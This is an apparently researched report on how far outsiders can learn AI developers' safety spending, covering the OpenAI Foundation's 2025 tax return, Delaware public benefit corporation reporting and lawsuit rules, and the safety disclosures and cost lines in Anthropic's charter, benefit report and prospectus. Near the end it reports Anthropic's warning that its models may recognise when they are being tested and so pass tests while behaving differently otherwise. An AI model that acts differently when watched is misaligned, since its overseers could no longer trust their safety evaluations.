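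*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the deal, says this provision requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. The text is narrower: it requires the company to meet the Foundation's reasonable requests, but does not mention the committee or set a minimum.

This is the only commitment in the agreement that directly concerns resources for the Foundation's work, and it makes their cost harder to see. Suppose the company lent the committee ten researchers who cost $1 million each per year. Because their work would be a donated service, the $10 million cost would appear in the company's private accounts but not among the Foundation's program service expenses. Schedule R might show that the two organisations shared employees, but not that those employees worked on safety. The contract that sets out the support is not public.

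### The return for 2025

The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 tax return. According to an excerpt of the Times report on Slashdot, the Foundation began the year with about $14 million. It ended the year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, for total assets of $167 billion. These values are estimates because the shares did not trade publicly. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations.

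Most of the grant money, and perhaps nearly all of it, came from the People-First AI Fund, which supports community organisations and is not about AI safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the fund gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025. Both figures closely match those in the return.

If the return counts all $40.5 million, other grants came to at most about $1 million, because "about $41 million" could be a rounded figure for as much as $41.5 million. On these assumptions, the nonprofit's safety grants fell by about four-fifths or more from their 2024 level, and their share of its total grants fell from at least 69% to less than 3%, while that total grew more than fivefold.

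This is an upper limit on safety grants, which may have been zero. The limit could be too low if the Foundation recorded some of the community grants in 2026, because more of the 2025 total could then have gone to other grants. The list of recipients in Schedule I would show how much went to safety, but the press accounts give only totals.

The Foundation started the year with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants, so it must have received at least $27 million during the year or promised grants that it would pay later. The company may have donated the difference. Form 990 has a separate revenue line for contributions from related organisations, so the full return should show whether it did.

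### Public charity status and the 5% rule

US tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. Private foundations usually get their money from one family or company. They generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, a minimum that doesn't apply to public charities. The New York Times described the OpenAI Foundation as "not private", which means it claims public charity status.

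A charity must state its basis for this claim in Schedule A, but press accounts of the 2025 return do not include that basis. One common basis is a public support test, which requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the general public, government or other public charities. A charity with as little as 10% can also qualify if other evidence shows that it is publicly supported. A gift from one private donor counts as public only up to 2% of total support.

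The returns on ProPublica cover four of the five years that such a test would use for 2025. From 2021 to 2024, the nonprofit received $5,032,269 in contributions and $1,078,463 in investment income. All but $9,110 of the contributions arrived in 2023. The nonprofit would have been far below the 10% minimum for those four years if the 2023 money came from one private donor, but it could have passed easily if the money came from another public charity. Its status under this test would depend on who gave that money and what the nonprofit received in 2025. A rise in the price of its OpenAI shares would not count as support, though dividends would.

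The 5% rule would require a private foundation with $167 billion in assets to pay out about $8.35 billion a year, or about $7 billion if the rights to further shares were excluded. The Foundation's 2025 grants equaled 0.025% of its year-end assets, although it had held the new stake for only two months. The $8.35 billion is a yearly rate rather than an amount due in 2025, because the actual rule uses average asset values over the year and gives a foundation until the end of the following year to pay.

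Not For Private Gain uses the 5% payout rule to argue that the Foundation is giving too slowly, especially since OpenAI's leaders expect very powerful AI soon. The comparison is fair as a measure of scale, but a private foundation could not simply replace the current Foundation. Tax law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a business's voting stock, which would be hard to reconcile with control of OpenAI. A foundation could also meet the payout rule by funding disease research and spend nothing on AI safety.

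### What the Foundation has pledged, approved and paid

The Foundation has announced much larger sums since the period the return covers. These are a mix of pledges, approved grants, and payments.

| Sum | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Pledged in October 2025, with no time frame | Health and AI resilience |
| At least $1 billion | Pledged in March 2026 for roughly the following year | Life sciences, AI resilience, jobs and communities |
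| $250 million | Committed in 2026 | Helping workers and economies adapt to AI |
| $50 million | Recipients announced in October 2026 | Second round of the People-First AI Fund |
| About $1 billion | Approved in the eight months to early December 2026 | No breakdown reported |
| Several hundred million dollars | Paid by early December 2026 | No breakdown reported |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some money more than once. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the $25 billion has no stated time frame. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников* describes the jobs programme, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 nonprofits in the second community round. The approved and paid totals come from 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account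 of the New York Times report. They cannot come from the return, whose reporting period ends in December 2025.

At least one pledge seems to be turning into grants. By December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion, the minimum it promised in March, although it had paid out less. However, at $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend.

"AI resilience" is the category most likely to include safety work, but it covers much more. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the programme. According to Observer, it includes model safety, protecting young users, and preparing for biological threats, whether natural or created with AI. The OpenAI Foundation's website describes it as support for technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. OpenAI's leaders have used the phrase even more broadly, to mean everything society might put in place to withstand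 and recover from disruption by AI.

AI resilience grants could fund both research on controlling advanced models, which would count as AI safety on almost any definition, and detection of natural disease outbreaks, which would not. Even an exact total for the programme would therefore not show how much went to making AI systems safe. The Foundation has not published how the $25 billion is split between health and resilience.

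Outsiders should be able to check some of this in Schedule I of the Foundation's 2026 return. If the Foundation keeps to its past timing, the return will appear around November 2027, more than a year and a half after the earliest of these grants.

### Grants and the company's own safety spending

The Foundation's grants are separate from OpenAI's spending on the safety of its own models. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objects that this description ignores the Foundation's duty to oversee safety. But his account of where the safety researchers work matches the tax returns since 2019.

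Leaked accounts reported by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* show that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. The Foundation's grants for all purposes equalled about 0.2% of the 2025 figure. If the company spent 1% of its research and development budget on safety, that would be $192 million, more than four times the Foundation's total grants. The actual share is unknown and could be much higher or lower, because the research and development total does not list safety separately.

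OpenAI has occasionally described changes in its safety spending without giving amounts. After the attack on Hugging Face, it said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when its models misbehave, the Los Angeles Times reports. It gave no starting figure, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase is. The agreements with the attorneys general don't require OpenAI to publish such a figure.

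Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the finances, such as whether the nonprofit's new wealth serves a charitable purpose. He considers it equally important whether the product itself serves humanity, which the tax forms are poorly suited to show.

Charitable grants can also cover business costs. In June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying from their for-profit businesses, and worried that the Foundation might cover costs that OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid. The same could happen with safety. If the Foundation paid a university to test OpenAI's models, it would list the payment as a grant on Schedule I, and its safety spending would rise. But if the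 company then cancelled tests it had planned to buy, OpenAI as a whole would spend no more on safety than before.

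## What must a public benefit corporation report, and to whom?

The Foundation's tax return leaves out OpenAI Group PBC's spending, but the company must give its stockholders a benefit statement at least every two years. Its board of directors chooses how to measure progress on the public benefit, and the law does not require the board to report how much the company spent on that benefit.

### The contents of a benefit statement

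The rules fill a few pages of the Delaware Code, under *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC's charter must name a public benefit, which Section 362 defines broadly as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on any group of people, organisations or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Making AI systems less dangerous would easily qualify.

Section 365 contains the directors' duty to balance this benefit against other interests, and section 366 lists four things that the benefit statement must contain:

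1. the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

The board's choice of standards determines which facts the company has to report. Suppose an AI developer's board sets the objective of releasing only models the company has tested for dangerous abilities, and adopts the share of models tested before release as its standard. The company might report that it tested all six of its new models and met its objective. That statement could satisfy all four requirements without giving any figures for money, staff time or computing power.

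If the board instead adopted a standard of using 5% of the company's computing power for alignment research, the company would have to give stockholders facts about that percentage. A benefit statement can therefore include a safety spending figure, but only if the directors decide to measure safety that way. They can change the standard for the next statement, and the statute doesn't require them to explain the change.

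Section 366 lets a company's charter or bylaws add three stricter requirements: issuing statements more often, making them public, and using a third-party standard or obtaining periodic certification. Stockholders of a Delaware corporation can generally amend its bylaws, so a large enough group could require publication even if the directors objected.

OpenAI Group PBC's first statement should be due by late October 2027, two years after the restructuring. Anthropic, incorporated in 2021, should have provided its first by 2023. A private company's statement goes to its investors, any employees who own shares and, in OpenAI's case, the Foundation. Once a company is listed, anyone can get the statement by buying a share, so it is much harder to keep from the public.

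OpenAI must also publish the yearly report it promised the attorneys general. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual review from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, notes that this commitment does not specify any metrics, a method for choosing them, or an external benchmark. The benefit statement that OpenAI must give its stockholders does have to include standards, but it need not be public. OpenAI could fix both problems by publishing that statement.

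### Who can sue?

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone else merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by an unsafe AI model might have other legal claims against its developer but could not sue the directors for neglecting the benefit in the company's charter.

Section 367 also requires stockholders who sue to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

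For a large AI developer, the 2% threshold is much higher than the $2 million one. The value of the Foundation's stake at the restructuring implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so 2% of it was worth about $10 billion. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, $2 million would have bought about 18,000 shares. Many investment funds could meet the $2 million threshold, but very few investors could meet the 2% threshold. Microsoft could do so alone, because it held about 27% of OpenAI when the restructuring closed, according to the Grunin Center. The Foundation could too, though it can remove the company's directors without going to court.

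Delaware has also extended the threshold to more kinds of lawsuit. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), an earlier version of section 367, covered only derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The current version covers any suit to enforce the balancing duty, including individual suits, so stockholders can't avoid the threshold by suing in their own names.

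Stockholders who meet the threshold still face a difficult legal test. A director's decision satisfies the balancing duty if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Suppose a board read and discussed a detailed memo on safety research, then cut the safety research budget by half to pay for a new product. The stockholders would probably lose unless they could show that the directors had a conflict of interest, and a director's ownership of company stock does not by itself create one.

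Even a successful suit might not lead to damages. If a director had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under Delaware's rules on directors' liability, unless the charter says otherwise. Delaware companies can use their charters to protect directors from paying damages for other breaches of duty, and many do. A court might instead order the company to stop or reconsider a decision. Stockholders could obtain internal spending records during the case, but winning would not create a continuing duty to report safety spending.

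Section 367 concerns the balancing duty and does not mention the benefit statement, so a stockholder with a smaller holding may be able to sue over a missing statement. But the PBC rules set no fine for failing to provide one, and they don't require any state official to check.

Courts have given little guidance on any of this. In *A Strong First Step* (2026), Michael Dorff, a law professor who generally supports PBCs, found no reported judicial opinions on how they or other benefit corporations are governed. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2018–2019* (2019) describes Impact Makers as one of the first US benefit corporations involved in a lawsuit, but other companies cannot learn what the duty requires from a lawsuit that ends without a reported opinion.

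### Inspecting the company's records

Any stockholder, regardless of how many shares they hold, can also demand to inspect a company's books and records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. They must have a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed this right by defining "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents. The list includes the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials directors received in connection with their decisions. It also includes annual financial statements and general communications to stockholders from the previous three years. Stockholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

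Several of these documents could be useful for studying safety spending. Recent benefit statements should qualify as communications to stockholders, so a new investor could request statements sent before they bought their shares. Board minutes should show when the directors adopted their standards for measuring the public benefit. If the directors approved a safety budget, stockholders should also be able to obtain the papers the directors received for that decision.

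The underlying records are much harder to get. A log of how much computing power each research team used would normally fall outside the definition unless the directors received it in connection with a decision. A court can order a company to produce other specific records, but only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential. The company can also impose reasonable limits on how stockholders use and share what they receive. An investor might therefore be satisfied about a safety figure after an inspection but be unable to publish the evidence.

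### Stricter rules in other states

Delaware's reporting rules are unusually loose. Most other states based theirs on a model law promoted by B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies for their social and environmental performance. A company can be a certified "B Corp" without having the legal status of a benefit corporation, and vice versa.

*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) compares the model law with Delaware's. The model law requires a company to send an annual report to shareholders, post it on its website and file it with the state. A company without a website must give a free copy to anyone who asks. The report must describe how far the company created a public benefit and what hindered it, and must assess the company's overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard. If the company changes its standard or applies it differently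 from one year to the next, it must explain why.

Most states adopted these rules without the requirement to file with the state. Murray lists California and Nevada among them. According to Unit of Impact, a company that helps businesses prepare benefit reports, California law requires the report to reach shareholders within 120 days of the end of the financial year. The report must also name anyone who owns 5% or more of the shares and disclose any connection between the corporation and the organisation that wrote the third-party standard. Nevada's rules covered xAI, the maker of the Grok models, until it gave up its benefit status.

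The table compares four of these state laws with the model.

| Law | How often | Must the public be able to read it? | Third-party standard | Filed with the state | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | At least every two years | No | Optional | No | Optional |
| Model law | Every year | Yes | Required | Yes | Not required |
| California | Every year | Yes | Required | No | Not required |
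| Nevada | Every year | Yes | Required | No | Not required |
| Minnesota | Every year | Yes | Required for companies with a general public benefit | Yes | Not required |

Other states have taken a middle course. Iowa requires a yearly report, but a company must use a third-party standard only if its charter, bylaws or board has chosen one, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California but are incorporated in Delaware, so California's benefit corporation law doesn't apply to them. A company's founders choose its reporting rules when they choose where to incorporate. Murray reports that B Lab's representatives thought Delaware's rules were too flexible because companies could issue statements less often and did not have to post or file them.

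Incorporating elsewhere would not necessarily have produced a safety spending figure, though. According to Murray's list, the only sum of money the model law requires in the report is directors' pay. A company may omit that from the public version, along with any "financial or proprietary information", so a developer that included its safety budget in the report to shareholders could remove it before posting the report online.

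The third-party standard might not help much either. It must assess the company's overall social and environmental performance, and a general standard could include working conditions, charitable giving and pollution without covering how the company tests AI models. A company can also use a standard without having anyone check its answers, for example by filling in B Lab's free assessment without paying for certification.

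### How many companies comply?

J. Haskell Murray, a professor at Belmont University, made an early count of benefit reports in July 2014. He chose Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii because they were the only states that had benefit corporation laws in effect before 2012 and made companies' formation dates freely available. He identified 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012, 23 of which had dissolved, merged or become inactive.

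Murray searched the websites of the remaining companies for a benefit report. If a company had no website, he tried to contact its managers or registered agent by email or LinkedIn. He did this within a week because he worried that word would spread and companies would quickly write reports in response to his questions.

Murray had expected 30% to 60% of companies to comply, but only 8 of the 100 active companies had a report. Of the 24 without a website, 22 did not reply and two admitted they hadn't produced one. Leaving out the 22 that did not reply would raise the rate only to about 10%. Murray kept them in because the law required them to give a report to anyone who asked.

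This was a small sample of young companies, some of which may barely have been operating. One company told him it had not written a report because it was still in a pilot phase and had no revenue, although the law had no such exception. The result is good evidence that early benefit corporations often ignored their reporting duty, but weak evidence of how a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, with a large legal department, would behave.

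In *Benefit Corporations*, Wilburn and Wilburn (2019) looked at a much larger group of 1,530 benefit corporations identified by B Lab and the state of Minnesota. They searched the companies' websites and found that most had no published report and many had no website. Some companies had excellent reports, but these companies had either focused on social responsibility before becoming benefit corporations or held B Lab certification. This suggests that the legal duty to report influenced reporting less than the companies' existing habits did.

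Neither method could measure compliance in Delaware, where a company can obey the law by sending its statement to stockholders without posting it online. It is also hard to tell which companies owe a statement. The Grunin Center could not find a comprehensive public list of Delaware's PBCs, although it expects the state to be one of the main centres for them. It confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations in 13 other jurisdictions. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, and only about 1,000 of those were in good standing.

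Minnesota enforces the duty to report. A company must file its report by the end of March and pay a fee of $35 or $55. If it misses the deadline, it loses its benefit status, and getting the status back costs at least $540, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information*. Under Minnesota Statutes (2025), shareholders can demand the fair value of their shares if the company loses its status because it intentionally failed to file.

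The state then posts the reports online. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025) links to reports from companies as different as Quality Bicycle Products and Lovejoy's Bloody Mary Mix. Anyone can read what these companies did in 2024, what got in their way and how much progress they made. Unlike any of Delaware's rules, this system makes a missing report obvious and gives the company a reason to file one.

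A legal duty to report does not ensure that the reports are informative. In *Mandatory ambiguity*, Lucas, Scheve and Gehman (2026) studied every report that Minnesota benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024. They developed a scale with five dimensions of report quality and had a language model score each report using written instructions. Certification by B Lab made reports longer and better. All the companies had the same legal duty to file, so the improvement came from B Lab, a private organisation with more detailed requirements.

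Resources also seem to matter in Italy, which has its own form of benefit corporation. *Sustainable but Not Accountable* (Riso, 2025) describes a study by Esposito and colleagues of 132 Italian companies, in which larger and more profitable ones tended to produce better reports. Large AI developers should be able to afford good reporting, but the study looked at general report quality, so it can't show whether they would choose to include safety spending.

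### What stock market listing adds

Some public benefits are easy to measure. Warby Parker, a listed PBC that sells glasses, has long given away a pair for each pair it sells, so it can count the pairs. Lemonade, a listed insurer, donates part of its leftover premiums to charities that its customers choose, so its benefit is partly a sum of money. AI safety is harder to measure because much of its value lies in accidents that don't happen. A developer can count tests, staff or computing hours, but these measure effort, not how much safer its systems have become.

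There is some evidence that listed PBCs disclose more than ordinary companies about nonfinancial matters. Dorff describes research by Patrick Corrigan, who compared how listed PBCs and similar traditional corporations reported on their workforces. Disclosure was generally poor, but the PBCs did better on several topics, including the board's oversight of workforce issues, employee engagement and staff demographics. Disclosing such information is more like describing safety governance than reporting a safety budget.

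Listed PBCs are also subject to federal securities law, which has much stronger enforcement than Delaware's PBC rules. Investors can sue a listed company for materially misleading statements. According to research by James Park that Dorff summarises, about a quarter of the listed PBCs named in Dorff's book *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* had faced federal securities class actions, and some of these cases survived motions to dismiss.

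Park warns that PBCs might exaggerate their social benefits as well as their profits. A listed developer that published a false safety spending figure could face a claim if the figure mattered to investors. That risk makes a published figure more credible, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to leave it out, since the PBC rules don't require it.

### Arguments over flexible reporting

Dorff agrees with critics that most states don't enforce the reporting duty, that most companies don't comply with it, and that courts are unlikely to second-guess how directors balance profit and purpose. He still defends the law because he thinks it can reinforce a commitment a company already has, even if it can't force one on an unwilling company. Writing a report gives directors a regular occasion to examine their decisions, and PBC status helps attract employees, investors and customers who may hold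 the company to its purpose.

He also thinks it is too early to impose stricter rules. Benefit corporations are still new, and nobody knows which rules would work best. Heavy penalties or frequent lawsuits might discourage nearly all companies from choosing the form, while a flexible law lets companies try different commitments in their charters. This argument has some force for AI safety, because researchers don't agree on what counts as safety work, and a rule written in 2013, when Delaware adopted its PBC law, would almost certainly have measured the wrong things.

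Critics reply that a commitment nobody can enforce may be worse than none. Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees with Dorff that these laws are better at reinforcing good conduct than at enforcing it, but is less optimistic about their effects. According to Dorff, Joo worries that the form creates a false impression of reform and might lead directors of ordinary companies to conclude that the law forbids them from pursuing social goals, which Joo thinks they were always free to do.

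Dana Brakman Reiser has argued since the early years of the benefit corporation that the form needs stronger enforcement. Reiser (2011) predicted in *Benefit Corporations* that weak enforcement would make it harder for these companies to attract new sources of funding. This part of her prediction has not held for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised enormous sums as PBCs. But their success with investors doesn't show that the public can trust their commitments, because many investors may have bought shares expecting large profits, and weak enforcement of the public benefit would not put them off.

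Reiser's more recent proposals, which Dorff also describes, include limits on how companies use their profits. Britain caps the dividends of community interest companies, and Romania requires social enterprises to devote a fixed percentage of profits to their social purpose. A rule like Romania's would be much easier to check than a duty to balance, because an accountant could compare the required amount with the amount spent. Reiser acknowledges that such rules may make it hard to raise enough capital to grow, which is a serious problem for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power. A percentage of profits would also require nothing from a developer that was losing money.

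In *Benefit Corporations*, Rocca (2025) reports that the firms sampled found the accounting for their benefits vague, inconsistent and open to cherry-picking. Rocca recommends standard accounting rules, inspections and penalties for companies that use the label without delivering real benefits.

Research on corporate sustainability reporting suggests that a precise rule could help. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (2026) found that companies were quick to take clearly defined steps, such as publishing a report or adopting a named reporting framework. The study measured associations with voluntary frameworks, so it can't show that a legal requirement would have the same effect. A clear rule also may not be enough, since the duty to publish a benefit report was clear and 92 of Murray's 100 companies had not met it. Minnesota's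 experience suggests that someone also has to check whether the report arrived.

Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, offers a reason to wait before changing the law. He compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been listed on a stock exchange, excluding shell companies created to buy other businesses, with those of similar ordinary corporations. Some PBCs had added several provisions to strengthen their social commitments, others had added none, and most fell in between. Companies with more experienced law firms were more likely to have such provisions, so Dammann suggests that weak charters may partly reflect inexperience and that practice could still improve.

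This explanation is less convincing for the largest AI developers, which can afford any law firm they want. Delaware law allows them to commit in their charters to yearly, public and independently certified reports. If one of their charters lacks these commitments, the most likely reason is that the company's founders, directors or investors did not want them.

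## What do Anthropic's charter and prospectus say about safety spending?

Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing AI responsibly but does not require it to spend a set amount on doing so. The prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026 gave outsiders their first full view of its accounts. It reports how much Anthropic spends on computing power but probably gives no figure for safety research.

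### The charter

While Anthropic was private, outsiders could learn about its legal commitments mainly from the certificates of incorporation that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. Willison compared the versions and found that Anthropic promised in the first, from 2021, to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later changed this phrase to "the long term benefit of humanity". The amended certificate of 7 May 2026 has the newer wording, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

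The full commitment is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for that benefit. It does not mention safety, although "responsibly" clearly suggests it. A popular and useful product alone might have satisfied the older wording, whereas the newer wording gives directors more reason to worry about disasters that are years away. Neither version includes a measurable quantity, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research, though Delaware law would have allowed Anthropic to include one.

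CNA reports that OpenAI's certificate requires its directors to set stockholders' interests aside on safety and security issues. The balancing duty that Anthropic describes on the cover of its prospectus has no such exception, so Anthropic's directors can weigh the cost to stockholders when they set a safety budget.

Anthropic's directors also have a lot of freedom in how they balance shareholders' interests against others. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Boston 25 News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. A PBC's directors could have weighed other interests, and a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that PBCs need not get the highest reasonable price when they are up for sale. The same freedom would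 protect Anthropic's directors whether they approved an expensive safety programme that reduced profits or a very small one.

### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic has published one account of its progress towards the public benefit in its charter, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026). No earlier benefit statement appears to be public, although Delaware requires one to stockholders at least every two years, so they should have received at least two by the end of 2025.

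The report has five goals, which Anthropic calls pillars. Two concern safety: solving the technical problems of AI safety, and making safety a universal practice backed by law. The others concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits widely. Anthropic assesses its own progress on each goal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, adds a closing commentary.

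This structure is close to what Delaware requires in a benefit statement, so the report may also serve as that statement, though Anthropic could send stockholders a separate document.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". Her figures there describe what people have done with Claude. For example, security teams used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and clinic records it helped organise in Burkina Faso revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These figures don't help a reader estimate how much money, staff time or computing power Anthropic devotes to safety.

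Anthropic can also report progress toward the goal of solving safety's technical problems by publishing results. For example, it could describe a new method for detecting deception in a model, with good evidence that it works, without disclosing what the research cost. That would be useful, but readers could not tell from it whether the company's safety effort was growing or shrinking relative to the rest of its work.

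Amodei promises a new report every year, which is more often than Delaware requires. Unless Anthropic also puts this promise in its charter or bylaws, the board could drop it or replace the five goals with others. The trustees' commentary gives a second opinion from people with no financial stake in the company, but it is not the kind of assurance an auditor provides.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that AI companies are well placed to choose their own measures of public benefit. She told the Associated Press that someone immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions or understand how to measure it.

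### References to safety in the prospectus

Anthropic writes at length in its prospectus about its purpose and about danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in 318 pages. Anthropic also warns investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve that purpose.

Risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages of main text (31%) in a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. They took up 38 of 277 pages (14%) in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic's risk factors had grown to more than 90 pages by the time it filed publicly, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

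Wang and Soni, who reviewed the September draft for Reuters, found that Anthropic did not disclose how much it was spending on safety research. That month, Anthropic had reported that safety accounted for 6% of its research computing in one sample week, which is a different measure from spending.

The public versions probably don't give a figure for safety spending either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists ten main findings from a close reading of the October text, and none is a safety figure. The National Law Review (2026) compared Anthropic's first confidential draft with the public filing and the amendment, looking for additions, omissions and blank spaces. The blanks it describes, most of which Anthropic filled in on 2 November, were for third-quarter results, contractual obligations, the share price and similar financial details, not a safety budget. A document this long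 could still contain a figure somewhere, but a company that presents itself as putting safety first would have had little reason to hide it there.

Anthropic did give a dollar figure in its prospectus for one kind of public-interest work. Hindustan Times reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and society. This research concerns jobs and growth, so it isn't safety spending in the sense of making AI systems safe.

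The amendment also contains a new warning about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Meeting it could trigger extra safety rules. More testing, tighter security or slower releases would all cost money, but the warning contains no cost estimate.

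### The expense lines

The table below gives the main cost figures reported from Anthropic's filings. The 2025 figures come from The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and the half-year operating results and computing costs come from its *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Rijo gives the third-quarter figures. Total costs are revenue plus the operating loss, and the last column is total costs minus computing and infrastructure.

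| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Total operating costs | Computing and infrastructure | All other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.06 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.33 billion | $5.3 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.14 billion | $3.30 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.97 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $16.98 billion | $8.95 billion | $8.03 billion |
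| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $17.52 billion | At least $5.0 billion, for short-term contracts alone | At least $2.0 billion, for matching donations |

The figures for 2026 come from interim accounts that no auditor had audited. The accounts for 2025 do have an auditor's opinion behind them.

Computing and infrastructure made up 53% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, down from 71% a year earlier. This spending covers both developing new models and answering customers' requests. Other costs rose more than eightfold over the same period. They must include the pay of nearly everyone at the company, from safety researchers to sales staff.

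US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development costs for the year, but not to break them down by purpose. Safety spending would also be spread over several lines of an income statement. The next table shows where each of the four kinds of work that could count as safety would normally go.

| Safety work | Usual expense line | Other costs in the same line |
|---|---|---|
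| Alignment research | Research and development | Research that makes models more capable |
| Testing models before release | Research and development | Ordinary product testing |
| Filters that block misuse by customers | Cost of revenue, because they run whenever customers use the product | The computing power that answers customers' requests |
| Security against theft of models | Research and development, or general and administrative costs | Protection of customer data and office systems |

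Counting the whole research and development line as safety spending would therefore include far too much and still miss the filters. The published totals are consistent with a safety budget of $100 million for the first half of 2026, which would have been 0.6% of Anthropic's operating costs, or one of $2 billion, which would have been 12%.

Staff numbers would be easier to split between safety and other work than computing costs, because most people work in one team at a time. But the headcount that Mowshowitz quotes from the prospectus, about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, also covers the whole company.

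Even if Anthropic did report its spending on safety computing separately, the dollar amount could be misleading. The company told investors that computing power rented at short notice costs significantly more than comparable power under its multi-year contracts. Suppose a safety team uses 10 million hours of chip time in a quarter. That would cost $20 million at $2 an hour under a long contract, but $40 million at $4 an hour on short notice. Reported safety spending would double for the same amount of computing.

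Anthropic could also devote more computing to safety without spending more. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for large amounts of cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic moved some of this computing from a product team to a safety team, its bill might not change. It would lose some product work, but the accounts don't record that loss. Hours of chip time, or a share of all chip time, would measure the change much better than dollars.

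### Uncertain returns and scarce computing power

Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. According to Wang and Soni, it called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive AI specialists and safety.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the technology. In the draft, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could pass any number of similar tests. Anthropic also warned that models sometimes develop abilities during training that go unnoticed until after release. It could double its testing budget and still miss a dangerous ability, so investors could not tell how safe its models are even from an accurate spending figure.

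The commercial returns are also uncertain. Anthropic said that new models increase customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Delaying a release for safety reduces its sales immediately, but competitors may share the benefit if the delay prevents an accident that would have damaged trust in the whole industry.

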